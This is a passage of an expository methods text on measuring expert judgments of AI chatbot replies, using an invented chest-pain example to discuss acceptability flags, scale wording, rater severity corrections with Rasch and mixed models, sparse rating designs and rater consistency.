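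Even perfectly measured distances between replies would not determine a pass mark. Whitfill and Slocum prove that distances, like comparisons, leave the absolute level of the scores unknown. For example, adding 30 points to all nine chest-pain replies would not change any preference between models.

### Why the survey needs both

The table adds two physicians, B and C, to the running example. Physician A is the one described earlier, and all the scores are invented.

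| Physician | Scores | Flagged reply | Where the cut-off could lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reply 5: 80; reply 9: 45; reply 2: 15 | 2 | Between 15 and 45 |
| B | Reply 7: 70; reply 4: 65; reply 3: 40 | 3 | Between 40 and 65 |
| C | Reply 6: 85; reply 7: 40; reply 2: 10 | 2 | Between 10 and 40 |

A score of 40 is acceptable to C and unacceptable to B, so no single cut-off on the scores would reproduce both physicians' flags. Researchers also could not work out a separate cut-off for each physician from the scores alone, because B could have given the same scores and flagged all three replies or none. Even with the flags, three replies locate a physician's cut-off only to within 25 or 30 points.

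Flags can't replace scores either. Physician A flagged neither reply 5 nor reply 9, so the flags don't show the 35-point difference between a good reply and a barely tolerable one. Pooling flags from several physicians recovers some information, because a reply that eight of nine physicians flag is probably worse than one that two of them flag. But this count only measures how many physicians reject a reply, so it can't rank replies that nobody rejects. If no physician flags reply 5 or reply 6, for example, the flags can't show that most of them think 6 is better. The survey also asks physicians to score the replies they flag, for reasons explained in a later section.

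Sometimes an expert flags one reply and gives a lower score to another without flagging it. Suppose physician D gives reply 3 a score of 55 and flags it, but gives reply 9 a score of 40 and leaves it unflagged. This need not be a mistake, because D's score reflects all of a reply's merits and faults, while the flag may depend on a single fault that the merits can't make up for. Reply 3 is clear and tells the patient to stop running, but it leaves a possible heart problem unexamined unless the pain returns. Reply 9 wastes an ambulance but is unlikely to harm the patient.

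D may also have pressed the wrong button, or become more lenient between the first reply and the last. Patterns across the panel can help researchers tell these explanations apart. If several physicians flag reply 3 despite giving it decent scores, the reply probably has a serious fault. If the reversals are scattered across replies, slips are more likely, and if they depend on which reply came first, the physicians' standards may be shifting during the task. With three replies each, a physician can produce at most two pairs of a flagged and an unflagged reply, so the 27 physicians give at most 54 chances to see a reversal. Asking physicians briefly at the end why they flagged a reply would help more. Asking immediately could teach them to make their later scores fit their flags.

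Researchers shouldn't correct these answers by changing the score or removing the flag, because that would assume that acceptability is just a point on the quality scale. The separate flag is there to test that assumption.

### How wording sets the cut-off

A flag's meaning depends on the question beside it. If the question is "Is this reply unacceptable?", the physician has to supply the standard. "Would you let this be sent to a patient?" is better because it names an action, but the answer still depends on the circumstances. A physician might allow a cautious, imperfect reply if the patient would otherwise get no answer, but reject it if a nurse could answer within the hour. The instructions should therefore specify who will receive the reply, whether anyone will check it first, and what happens if the physician rejects it.

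Evidence from AI judges shows how far instructions can move a cut-off. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten language models the correct answers to 600 difficult questions and had them decide whether other answers were correct. Under the shortest instructions, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they accepted, and the rest were right answers that they rejected. Under the most detailed instructions, wrong answers that they accepted made up 52.4% of errors. Overall accuracy barely changed, so the longer instructions made the judges stricter but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

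The numbers on a scale also affect the ratings. In the same study, the models rated how toxic some sentences were on four different scales, and the researchers converted all the ratings to a range of 1 to 7. Changing only the scale moved a judge's average by as much as 0.93 points. Most of the discrepancy came from a scale of −3 to 3, on which the models' ratings were too high. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think the models probably treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the midpoint between no toxicity and maximum toxicity. Explaining in detail what each number meant reduced the problem. People may respond differently from language models, so a survey team should test its own wording on a few experts first.

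An older experiment used the same numbers as the chest-pain survey. Sherif reports that Carolyn Sherif asked people to sort cards numbered 1 to 100 into as many groups as they liked. With bare numbers, people made convenient groups based on tens. When the numbers had dollar signs and stood for clothing prices, the groups reflected each person's income and social standing, because people differed about what was cheap or expensive. A physician given a bare scale from 0 to 100 may likewise settle on round numbers or rely on a private idea of what 50 means.

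Labels reduce this freedom but don't remove it. Bansal and colleagues told both human raters and GPT-3.5-Turbo that 7 meant a response they couldn't think how to improve. The people gave a large share of responses a 7, while the model did so less than 5% of the time. The label for 1 covered both useless responses and ones that could cause real damage. The flag helps to distinguish these two faults, since a useless response may be harmless.

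Researchers could instead build the cut-off into the scale by labelling 50 as "just good enough to send". Medicine's 1-to-9 appropriateness scale, described in a later section, works in a similar way. Raters would then have one less question to answer, but they couldn't record reversals like physician D's.

Examples in the instructions can also shift judgments. Sherif, Taub and Hovland, in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, explain that a reference point sometimes pulls people's judgments towards it and sometimes pushes them away. If the instructions include a sample of an unacceptable reply, every physician should see the same one. The sample will still influence their judgments, but its influence won't differ between physicians.

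### Earlier methods for measuring what people accept

Social psychologists measured ranges of acceptable positions long before AI systems existed. Sherif objected that paired comparisons hide the limits of what a person accepts, and recommended first finding those limits and then ordering the items within them.

Sherif and Carl Hovland developed a way to do this and described it in their book *Social judgment* (1961). In a study of the 1956 US presidential election that used this approach, the researchers wrote nine statements, ranging from the view that a Republican victory was absolutely essential to the same view of a Democratic victory. Each person received four copies of the list. They marked the statement most acceptable to them on the first copy and any others they accepted on the second. On the other two copies, they marked the most objectionable statement and any others they objected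 to.

The statements a person accepts are their latitude of acceptance, those they object to are their latitude of rejection, and those they leave unmarked are their latitude of non-commitment. Sherif reports results from 406 people, including active campaigners, at three universities. Most people with strongly partisan positions rejected more statements than they accepted. This was much less common among moderates, and people whose favourite was the middle statement, as a group, accepted and rejected equal numbers.

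The position of a person's favourite statement may explain part of this. Suppose everyone accepts their favourite and any statement within two steps of it. Someone whose favourite is in the middle of a nine-point list would accept five statements, but someone whose favourite is at the end would accept only three, because the list stops there. McCroskey suggested in *Latitude of Acceptance and the Semantic Differential* that such ceiling effects might contribute to the narrow latitudes of people with strong views. Sherif's team had tried to prevent the problem by making the end statements very extreme, and even committed campaign workers were reluctant to endorse them.

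The chest-pain survey could have the same problem. If no physician flags reply 9, researchers can't tell how much urgency would be too much. They may need to add a reply that goes further, such as one telling the patient to call an ambulance and take several heart medicines while waiting.

The survey's flag has no equivalent of the latitude of non-commitment, so a blank flag can mean either that a physician would allow the reply or that the physician couldn't decide. An "unsure" option, like the one in the Pluralis benchmark, would separate the two. It seems worth adding because physicians are most likely to be undecided about replies near the edge of the acceptable range, where a few misread answers could move the boundary.

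Jackson (1963), in *A Conceptual and Measurement Model for Norms and Roles*, took up Sherif's idea that a social norm covers a range of behaviour. Jackson's return potential model starts with a situation and arranges possible acts along one dimension. In one situation from a study of four state mental hospitals, a patient asked a psychiatrist for three days' leave to go home with his wife. Staff rated six possible responses, each more authoritative than the last, on a nine-point scale from "approve highly" to "disapprove highly".

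Jackson averaged the ratings for each act and plotted them as a curve. The highest point on the curve is the ideal behaviour, and the acts whose average is on the approving side are the range of tolerable behaviour. Jackson didn't need a separate flag because the scale has a point of indifference between approval and disapproval. But a rater can disapprove of something without forbidding it, as when physician A might mildly disapprove of reply 9 and still let the chatbot send it.

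An average can also hide disagreement among the physicians. If half of them rate a reply +4 and the other half rate it −2, the average is +1 and the reply counts as tolerable, although half the panel disapproves of it. Jackson therefore measured agreement separately.

Jackson tried several measures of the range's width and found them all difficult to use because they depend on the units and length of the scales. For instance, suppose physicians approve of five of the nine replies, numbers 4 to 8, or 56%. If the researchers had left out replies 1 and 2 as too reckless to test, the same physicians would have approved of five out of seven, or 71%. Because the percentage depends on which replies the researchers include, a survey should report which replies are acceptable.

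### Asking for the range directly

Researchers could ask each physician to mark the acceptable range on a line from "carry on as normal" to "call an ambulance", instead of asking them to judge individual replies. One answer would cover the full range of urgency, whereas each physician in the incomplete design judges only three replies.

Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020), in *Capturing Richer Information*, tested whether people can answer this way. Forty people, mostly from a university community, answered questions by drawing an ellipse around part of a scale on a touchscreen. First they copied ranges from a chart of animals' lifespans, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat. On average, the midpoints of their ellipses correlated at 0.97 with the correct midpoints, and the widths correlated at 0.89 with the correct widths.

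Participants looked at rows of seven marbles and drew ellipses to mark how many in each row were blue. Some rows contained more blue marbles than others, so the correct answer could be a range. Most of the marbles were hidden at first, which added uncertainty. On average, the midpoints of the ellipses had a correlation of 0.90 with those of the possible ranges, and the widths had a correlation of 0.75. People widened their ellipses by about the right amount when the rows differed, but by only about four-fifths of the right amount when marbles were hidden, which suggests overconfidence.

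This difference matters because an interval can represent either a true range, like the numbers on a die, or uncertainty about a single value, like a guess at the next roll. In *Contextual Intelligent Decisions*, Mafeni Mase, Pekaslan and colleagues (2022) used intervals in the second way. They asked lorry drivers, fleet managers and other experts how various factors affect driving, on a scale from 1 to 9, and treated a wide interval as a sign that the expert was unsure. But a physician who marks a wide range of acceptable advice may be sure that all of it is acceptable. Researchers need to explain in the instructions which meaning they want.

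People also don't always notice when a question is ambiguous. Ellerby and colleagues asked about a recycling rate of 10% that increases "by 50%". Some people apparently took this to mean 15% and others 60%, but their intervals were not significantly wider than those for a clear question. Physicians with different ideas of "acceptable" could likewise draw narrow ranges while answering different questions.

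The lifespan and marble tasks had correct answers, but acceptability judgments don't. The results show that people can draw a range they have in mind, but they don't show that physicians know in advance where their limits lie. Asking physicians directly for a range also assumes that only urgency matters and that the acceptable range has no gaps. Reply 6 could recommend the right level of urgency and still contain a dangerous medication error, which a physician would notice only by reading the reply.

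The direct question would work best at the end of the survey, after the physicians have scored and flagged actual replies. If a physician's range includes a reply they flagged, the researchers can ask whether the problem was the reply's urgency or something else in the text.

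## How can a strict expert be told apart from a poor output?

In the nine-block plan, three physicians rate reply 5 (see a doctor this week) and three others rate reply 6 (see a doctor today or tomorrow). Suppose the replies are equally good, and a typical physician would give either one 70. One of reply 5's raters scores everything 15 points low, so the reply gets 70, 70 and 55, an average of 65. One of reply 6's raters scores everything 15 points high, so that reply gets 70, 70 and 85, an average of 75. The averages differ by 10 points only because of who rated each reply.

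Severity is a rater's tendency to score lower than others do, whatever the output. Researchers can't tell from these six scores alone whether reply 5 is worse or had a severe rater, but they can find out using the scores the six physicians gave to other replies.

### Comparing experts through the outputs they share

With an overall mean added, the additive model from the section on dividing the work becomes:

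score = overall mean + output + rater + error

The output term is the number of points by which a reply is better or worse than average. The rater term is negative for a severe physician and positive for a lenient one. The error term covers everything else, including one physician's particular reaction to one reply.

The table gives all the scores from the six physicians. It leaves out random error to keep the arithmetic simple.

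| Physician | Scores for other replies | Score for reply 5 or 6 | Lead over the average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Reply 1: 10; reply 8: 50 | Reply 5: 70 | 40 |
| Severe | Reply 2: 5; reply 9: 25 | Reply 5: 55 | 40 |
| Typical | Reply 3: 40; reply 7: 50 | Reply 5: 70 | 25 |
| Typical | Reply 1: 10; reply 9: 40 | Reply 6: 70 | 45 |
| Lenient | Reply 2: 35; reply 7: 65 | Reply 6: 85 | 35 |
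| Typical | Reply 3: 40; reply 8: 50 | Reply 6: 70 | 25 |

The severe physician gave reply 2 a score of 5, and the lenient physician gave it 35. They read the same reply, so the 30-point gap must come from the physicians. The last column removes each physician's severity with the subtraction from the section on dividing the work. Replies 5 and 6 each score 35 points higher than their companions on average. Both have the same six companions, so the two replies are equally good.

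With real data, software estimates all the terms together by least squares, choosing the values that minimise the sum of the squared errors. At the best fit, each reply's value is the average of its scores after subtracting its raters' effects, and each rater's effect is the average of that rater's scores after subtracting the replies' values.

MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2015) point out in *Calibration with confidence* that a connected design gives a unique solution once the researchers fix a zero point, for example by making the rater terms average zero. The model therefore measures severity relative to the rest of the panel, so the estimates would not reveal it if all 27 physicians were too strict.

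MacKay and colleagues simulated a panel of 15 assessors scoring 3,000 items from 0 to 100. The assessors' severity had a standard deviation of 15 points. With two assessors per item, plain averages had a mean error of about 10 points. Reducing that to 6 points took more than six assessors per item with plain averages, but only two or three with the additive model. But each simulated assessor scored at least 400 items, so the model could estimate their severity very precisely. A physician who rates three replies provides much less data for that estimate.

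The same researchers also adapted data from a university's competition for research grants, in which 11 assessors graded 43 proposals, with two assessors per proposal. The top ten proposals would have received funding, and correcting for severity replaced four of them. The correction was large, with estimated rater terms ranging from −21 to +15 points, but a statistical comparison could not establish which method fitted the data best. MacKay and colleagues concluded that the competition needed a better design, and suspected that more than two assessors per proposal would have settled the question.

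### A model for ordered categories

The additive model assumes that equal differences in points mean equal differences in quality, which the previous section gave reasons to doubt. It also ignores the ends of the scale, since a physician who is 15 points lenient can't give 110 to a reply that deserves 95.

Examiners in education and medicine often use the many-facet Rasch model instead, which requires only ordered categories. It extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch for questions with right and wrong answers, in which the log-odds of a right answer equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The many-facet version applies the same idea to each step up a rating scale. If P(x) is the probability that a rater chooses category x, and P(x − 1) is the probability of the category just below it, then:

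log(P(x) / P(x − 1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ(x)

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | Quality of the output |
| δ | Difficulty of the criterion, since it may be harder to score well on accuracy than on clarity |
| ρ | Severity of the rater |
| τ(x) | Threshold for category x, or how hard it is to move up from the category below |

All four terms are measured in logits, the units of log-odds. The chest-pain survey uses a single score, so it doesn't need δ. To use the model, the researchers could sort the scores into four bands: poor, fair, good and excellent. Suppose the thresholds for fair, good and excellent are −1.5, 0 and 1.5. For a reply with θ = 1 and a typical physician with ρ = 0, the log-odds of "good" over "fair" are 1, so "good" is about 2.7 (e¹) times as likely as "fair". For the same reply, a severe physician with ρ = 1 is equally likely to choose "good" or "fair".

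The table gives all the probabilities for this reply and for a worse one with θ = −1. It includes a third physician, with thresholds of −4, 0 and 4, who is no more severe than the typical one but avoids the ends of the scale.

| Physician | Reply | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | Better | 2% | 18% | 50% | 30% |
| Typical | Worse | 30% | 50% | 18% | 2% |
| Severe | Better | 9% | 41% | 41% | 9% |
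| Severe | Worse | 59% | 36% | 5% | 0% |
| Avoids the ends | Better | 0% | 26% | 70% | 4% |
| Avoids the ends | Worse | 4% | 70% | 26% | 0% |

A severe physician scores both the better and the worse reply too low. A physician who avoids the ends of the scale scores the better reply too low and the worse one too high, an effect known as central tendency or centrality. Subtracting a constant from this physician's scores would not correct the effect, and the model can represent it only if each rater has their own thresholds.

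McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, fitted the model to 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for physicians. Two examiners watched the candidate perform each task and marked independently on a four-point scale from "clear fail" to "clear pass", so a consistent gap between their marks could only come from the examiners. Of the variation that the model attributed to candidates, examiners and tasks, 87% came from candidates, 12% from examiners and 1% from tasks. Correcting for severity would have changed the result for about 4% of candidates, most of them near the pass mark.

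The thresholds were almost evenly spaced, at −1.39, 0 and 1.30 logits, so treating the four marks as equally far apart did no harm, though only fitting the model could show this. The choice is less clear for the chest-pain survey, because sorting 100 possible scores into four bands discards detail that a small panel can't easily spare. It seems sensible to fit both models and look closely at any reply whose standing depends on the choice of model.

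### Adding the flag

A severe physician is not necessarily strict about what a chatbot may send. Someone who never gives more than 70 may still let nearly everything through. To measure both tendencies, researchers can model the score and the flag together. Let Q be the score a typical physician would give a reply. Then:

score = Q − s + error

log(P(flag) / P(no flag)) = a × (c − Q)

Here s is the physician's severity in points. The physician's cut-off, c, is the quality at which they are equally likely to flag a reply or not. The number a sets how quickly the chance of a flag rises as quality falls. If a is 0.1 per point, the physician flags a reply 10 points below their cut-off 73% of the time, and one 30 points below it 95% of the time.

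Both equations contain Q, so the panel's scores put all the cut-offs on a common scale. Physicians B and C from the previous section, for example, could have the same standard but use the scoring scale differently. B's scores and flags placed the cut-off between 40 and 65, while C's placed it between 10 and 40, which makes C look much more tolerant. But C also gave reply 7 a lower score than B did, 40 compared with 70. If the rest of the panel's scores show that B is typical and C scores 15 points low, C's cut-off lies between 25 and 55 on the common scale. B and C could then have the same cut-off, somewhere between 40 and 55.

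Three flags are too few to estimate each physician's cut-off separately. If a physician flags nothing, their cut-off could be anywhere below the worst reply they saw. The model can instead treat severities and cut-offs as draws from a population of physicians, and estimate the average of each, how much each varies, and how strongly the two are correlated. In *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) consider this kind of population-level inference feasible with many raters but difficult with about five.

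The closest tests of such a model come from an examination for doctors who trained abroad and want to work in the UK's National Health Service. In each short simulated consultation, one examiner gives the candidate a score from 0 to 12 and an overall grade of fail, borderline, satisfactory or good. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, used more than 313,000 consultations to estimate how strict 862 examiners were on each measure. The two estimates correlated at 0.76, so examiners who gave low scores usually gave low grades too, though with many exceptions. Examiners accounted for 16% of the variation in scores and 8% of the variation in grades. If physicians rating AI outputs behave similarly, their flags may depend less on who is rating than their scores do, although the grades contained more unexplained variation.

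In *Towards a more nuanced conceptualisation of differential examiner stringency in OSCEs*, Homer (2023) predicted each score from the grade, using a model in which the starting level and the number of points per grade varied by examiner. A typical examiner gave a candidate 31% of the available points for a fail and about 17.5 percentage points more for each higher grade. The standard deviation of the examiners' starting levels was nearly 7 percentage points. Two examiners who agree that a candidate should fail may therefore give scores more than 10 percentage points apart, which is good evidence against using the same cut-off on every examiner's scores to judge acceptability.

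An examination grade differs from a flag, and Homer's joint model treats the grade as free of error, though no single judgment is. The results also depended on whether the two measures were analysed separately or jointly. Removing examiner differences lowered the examination's pass marks by about 3 percentage points in the separate analysis but raised them by about 1 point in the joint model. Researchers who estimate physicians' cut-offs should therefore check whether another reasonable model changes their estimates.

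### How the models can fail

All these models assume that a rater is equally severe on every output. If a cardiologist is strict only about replies that tell the patient to wait, a single severity estimate will be too high for some replies and too low for others. *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, a study of clinical examinations, notes that the Rasch model adjusts only for consistent differences between examiners, so interactions between particular examiners and students still affect the scores. The standard model also assumes that severity stays constant over a session and that all raters are equally consistent. Mignemi and colleagues relax these assumptions by adding terms for each rater's consistency, for a rater's bias towards a particular subject, and for the influence of the previous subject. Estimating these terms requires far more than three ratings per physician.

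Researchers check the model's assumptions by comparing the observed ratings with the predicted ones. They often summarise each rater's fit with a mean-square statistic, which is the average squared gap between the two after scaling by the gap expected from chance. The model predicts a value near 1. A much larger value means the rater is erratic, and a much smaller one means the ratings are suspiciously regular. In the physicians' examination, only 3 of 1,259 examiners had a value above 2. Candidates in the middle of the ability range fitted the model less well, probably because some were good at cardiology and poor at neurology, whereas the model gives each candidate a single ability.

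The same comparison can identify troublesome outputs. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the ratings that eight humans and 17 language models gave 1,600 news summaries. For each summary and criterion, they averaged the absolute gaps between actual and predicted ratings. A large average gap marks a summary whose ratings remain scattered after accounting for rater severity. The human and AI raters agreed moderately about which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37, but their average gaps had a correlation of only 0.15. An AI judge that roughly matches the panel's scores may therefore predict poorly which replies the physicians will disagree about.

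To check the joint model, researchers can look for replies that get more flags than the model predicts from their scores. Reply 3 would be one if several physicians reacted to it as physician D did in the previous section. If the researchers find such a reply, they can add a term to the flag equation for its fault.

Central tendency is harder to detect. A rater who uses only the middle categories has widely spread thresholds, like the −4, 0 and 4 in the example, so researchers can measure the spread with the standard deviation of each rater's thresholds. They can also check whether a rater scores outputs with low model estimates too high and outputs with high estimates too low. Jin and Eckes (2022) found in simulations that both checks ranked raters well by centrality, especially with many examinees and criteria. The mean-square statistic was much less reliable, and was sometimes misleading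 when criteria differed greatly in difficulty.

With only three scores from each physician, none of these checks can confidently single out an individual. The strata help a little because they give every physician a reason to use a wide range of scores. The flag also helps when a physician's scores are close together. A physician who scores three replies 45, 50 and 55 may be avoiding the ends of the scale or may find all three mediocre. If the physician flags the 45 and allows the others, the 10-point spread includes a difference between unacceptable and acceptable replies.

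### How much can thin data support?

Most research on incomplete rating designs comes from examinations, where each examiner usually marks many candidates. In the chest-pain survey, each reply received nine ratings, but each physician gave only three. In the physicians' examination, the estimate of an examiner's severity had a standard error of 0.19 logits after 50 candidates and 0.09 after 200. If the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of candidates, it would be nearly 0.8 after three, more than twice the standard deviation of severity among the examiners. Scores out of 100 carry more information than four-point marks, but an estimate of one physician's severity from three scores would still be very rough.

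The survey mainly needs good estimates for the replies, and having few links between raters affects these less than it affects the estimates for raters. In *The Stabilizing Influences of Linking Set Size and Model–Data Fit*, Wind and Jones (2018) simulated large assessments in which few ratings linked the raters. Changing the number of links, how well they fitted the model, or the ability level of the linking candidates made little difference to the estimates for examinees and tasks. The estimates for raters were also fairly robust, but they worsened more with fewer links. In the simulation in *Determining the influence of different linking patterns*, estimates correlated at 0.99 or higher whether each examiner shared three, six or eight performances with others.

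The same article cites a study by Wind and others in which estimates of performance became steadily less consistent as the number of shared performances fell. It also found very little evidence for the common advice that 7% of the data is enough to link examiners. Connection can fail even in large datasets. When McManus and colleagues combined two consecutive sittings of their examination, the examiners fell into 19 groups that couldn't be compared with each other, although any three sittings they tried were connected.

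*Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tests a statistical method for repairing sparse ratings after data collection, using simulations and 13 raters' scores for 75 high-school musical performances. The method estimated performers' abilities about as well as a partly connected design would have, but its estimates of raters' severity were less stable. Cut-offs in the chest-pain survey are also properties of raters, so the panel's ratings could rank the nine replies fairly well and still leave individual physicians' cut-offs uncertain.

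Correcting for rater strictness can make estimates worse when data are sparse. In one study, eight raters scored the same 24 essays, and researchers extracted 80 incomplete datasets from the full one to see how well each reproduced its results. The number of raters per essay mattered most. In many cases, particularly with few links between raters, plain averages came closer to the full results than averages corrected with the Rasch model.

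This can happen in the chest-pain plan because adjusting for a physician's severity adds the random errors in that physician's other scores. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two replies in the same stratum when each reply has nine ratings, physicians are assigned at random, and each score has a random error of 15 points.

| Standard deviation of severity | Plain averages | After correction |
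|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 points | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| 15 points | 10.0 | 8.7 |
| 20 points | 11.8 | 8.7 |

Correcting scores for severity improves precision only when the standard deviation of severity is above about 10.6 points, which is the random error divided by √2. The grant assessors' estimated severities had a standard deviation of about 11 points, some of which was estimation error. If physicians differ by a similar amount, correcting their scores would hardly change the precision.

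A mixed model, which Homer used, can partly correct scores for differences in rater severity. It treats raters' severities as random draws, estimates from the data how much they vary, and applies more of the correction when that variation is larger relative to the random error. A mixed model is probably the best default for a survey with three scores per expert.

In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects* (2019), Wind and Jones tested whether researchers can still detect unusual raters under three incomplete designs, including one in which everyone rates the same anchor performances. They simulated raters who were severe, lenient or favoured the middle of the scale. Researchers could detect these raters under all three designs, but each statistic's sensitivity depended on the design, the type of rater and how common such raters were.

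The main alternative to Rasch models is generalizability theory, which divides the total variation in scores among outputs, raters and everything else. Linacre (1993) compares the two in *Generalizability Theory and Rasch Measurement*. Generalizability theory produces a table of variances and an overall measure of dependability, whereas a Rasch analysis gives a standard error for each estimate and identifies individual ratings that are improbable under the model. Wind, Jones and Grajeda (2023), in *Does Sparseness Matter?*, compared them on simulated sparse data. Both gave useful information about the quality of the ratings, but centrality and bias were easier to detect with the Rasch model. A survey team could use generalizability theory to plan how many physicians to use and a Rasch or mixed model to examine their ratings.

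### Correcting human labels in AI evaluation

AI developers rarely make such corrections. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, tried one on data OpenAI released from an early project on human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of 639 news articles from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, including 17 model variants, human writers, and a baseline that copied an article's first three sentences.

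The researchers used a many-facet Rasch model with separate thresholds for each rater to represent both severity and central tendency. Most raters were close to average in severity, but three were consistently lenient and three tended to be severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also had very widely spaced thresholds, a sign of central tendency.

The correction changed the ranking. On plain averages, T5, which was trained on example summaries, scored highest among the models, and the best model trained with human feedback came third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback came first and second, ahead of T5 and the human-written summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the change partly to Rater 10 and other severe raters who had scored one of the two models.

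The new ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers fitted a separate model to each of the 19 sources because they could not estimate a single model for all of them from the data. Each model has its own zero point, so unless those zero points are linked, a source's higher estimate doesn't establish that it is better than another source. Most raters also scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, so a severe rater would have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount, and severity alone should have had little effect on the plain ranking. The researchers call their work a proof of concept, and it gives good reason to examine how individual raters behave before averaging their scores.

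In another application, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026), the raters were nine language models. The study used a collection of 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions about hatefulness. An earlier Rasch analysis had placed the comments and questions on a common scale. Sachdeva and Boudol had the models answer the same questions about 70 of the comments, fixed the comments and questions at their human-based positions, and estimated only the models' severity and thresholds. This avoids the problem of separate zero points, since every model's severity is relative to the same human scale.

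A "severe" model here is one that is less likely to call a comment hateful. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, with a correlation of 0.52 between severity and a general index of ability. The thresholds also revealed a problem with the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanisation. "Strongly agree" should be harder to reach than "agree", but the models' thresholds for these questions were out of order. The models still agreed well with each other about violence, so checking agreement alone would have missed the problem.

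Sachdeva and Boudol follow a tradition that treats poor fit as information about the raters or questions rather than as a reason to add terms to the model. Mignemi and colleagues extend the model. The stricter tradition has some merit for a survey of acceptability, because a reply whose flags don't match its scores may be the survey's most useful finding. Extra terms are still worthwhile when they represent something the researchers can interpret, such as a dangerous omission in reply 3.

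### When severity is a legitimate standard

Statistical corrections adjust a severe rater's scores towards the panel's average, but the severe rater may be right. McManus and colleagues mention a proposal to call strict examiners "patient centred", because they want to protect patients from poorly trained doctors. An emergency physician who has seen heart attacks begin with a pain that went away may score every reply that sounds cautious but would delay care 15 points lower than the rest of the panel. If the physician's colleagues underestimate the danger, the correction removes the best judgment in the data.

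The scores alone cannot show whether severity reflects knowledge or habit. In the physicians' examination, examiners who had assessed more candidates were slightly stricter, but McManus and colleagues could not tell whether experience had made them strict or strict examiners had chosen to examine more often. Homer argues that using corrected scores to decide individual results is hard to justify, and warns that simple corrections might do more harm than good in many settings.

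One option is to balance the raters instead of adjusting their scores. McManus and colleagues suggest pairing a strict examiner with a lenient one, so that every candidate faces a similar mix and the raw marks can be used. The chest-pain researchers don't know in advance who is strict, but they can have each specialty complete one round of the plan, as described earlier. If emergency physicians are stricter as a group, their standard affects every reply equally, and nobody has to decide whether it is a bias.

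Another reply depends on what the correction is for. Suppose 9 of the 27 physicians would flag reply 4, which recommends a routine appointment, and the other 18 would allow it. Nine physicians actually rate it. If five of them happen to be strict, 56% of its raters flag it, and if only one is, 11% do. Researchers have good reason to remove this luck. But they could do so in two ways, with very different results:

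- They could estimate what a physician with a typical cut-off would do. That physician allows reply 4, so the objections of a third of the panel disappear.
- They could estimate what share of the whole panel would flag the reply if everyone had rated it. The answer is 33%, which keeps the strict physicians' standard and removes only the accident of who rated what.

The joint model can produce both figures, and for acceptability the researchers should report the panel's share. Each physician gives only three flags, so the researchers can't reliably identify the strict physicians, and the estimate will move only part of the way from 56% or 11% towards 33%. It makes more sense to correct scores for severity, because two physicians who would allow exactly the same replies may still disagree about whether a decent one deserves 60 or 75.

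## How consistent are experts, and what does their disagreement mean?

A physician who flags a chatbot's reply today might allow it next month. Two physicians might also consistently flag different replies because they want different things from a chatbot. Researchers need to measure both how consistent each physician is and how much physicians agree with each other, because extra ratings can average out a physician's changes of mind but not differences between physicians' standards.

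The error term in the previous section's models combines two kinds of variation. One is momentary, as when a physician skims a sentence or hesitates between 60 and 70. The other is a physician's stable reaction to a particular reply, such as a dislike of its tone that would lower the score every time.

### Would an expert give the same answer twice?

Repeat ratings separate the momentary part of the random error from the stable part. Suppose the 27 physicians score their three replies again a month later, and the differences between their old and new scores have a standard deviation of 12 points. Each difference includes the momentary errors of two scores, so the momentary error in one score has a standard deviation of 12/√2, or about 8.5 points. If the total random error has a standard deviation of 15 points, as assumed in the running example, the stable part has a standard deviation of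 √(15² − 8.5²), or about 12.4 points, because variances add. About two-thirds of the error variance would then come from lasting differences in how physicians judge particular replies.

A few weeks seems a reasonable delay before asking a physician to score the same three replies again. After ten minutes the physician will remember the first scores, and after a year medical guidelines may have changed.

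Experts can change their minds often. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who scored business proposals. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores were the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't report how many scores were compared, and these percentages could come from as few as eight. The result is a good reason to collect repeat ratings, but it doesn't reliably predict how much those ratings would change.

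Experts can sometimes correct their own ratings just by rechecking them. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains ratings of 951 critiques of short texts on topics such as ethics, politics and AI safety. Raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several measures, including how strongly it refuted the text. For a test set of 52 critiques, Cooper rechecked most of her own ratings before seeing anyone else's. The average distance between her ratings and the group's eventual average fell by more than a third, from 0.123 to 0.077.

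Rereading may not account for all of that drop. Cooper had made many of her original ratings under earlier versions of the instructions, and she could consult AI judges' ratings while rechecking, though these seemed to help little. The group average also includes her own ratings.

### Order, contrast and drift

Suppose physicians score the first reply they see 3 points too high and the last one 3 points too low. Random order keeps this effect from favouring any particular reply. It still adds noise to individual scores, but only enough to raise the random error from 15 to about 15.2 points.

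Flag rates need more careful interpretation. If 20% of physicians flag reply 3 when it comes first, 35% when it comes second and 50% when it comes last, a survey with balanced orders will report 35%. That figure allows a fair comparison with the other replies, but it doesn't show how many physicians would flag reply 3 if they read it alone, as the patient will.

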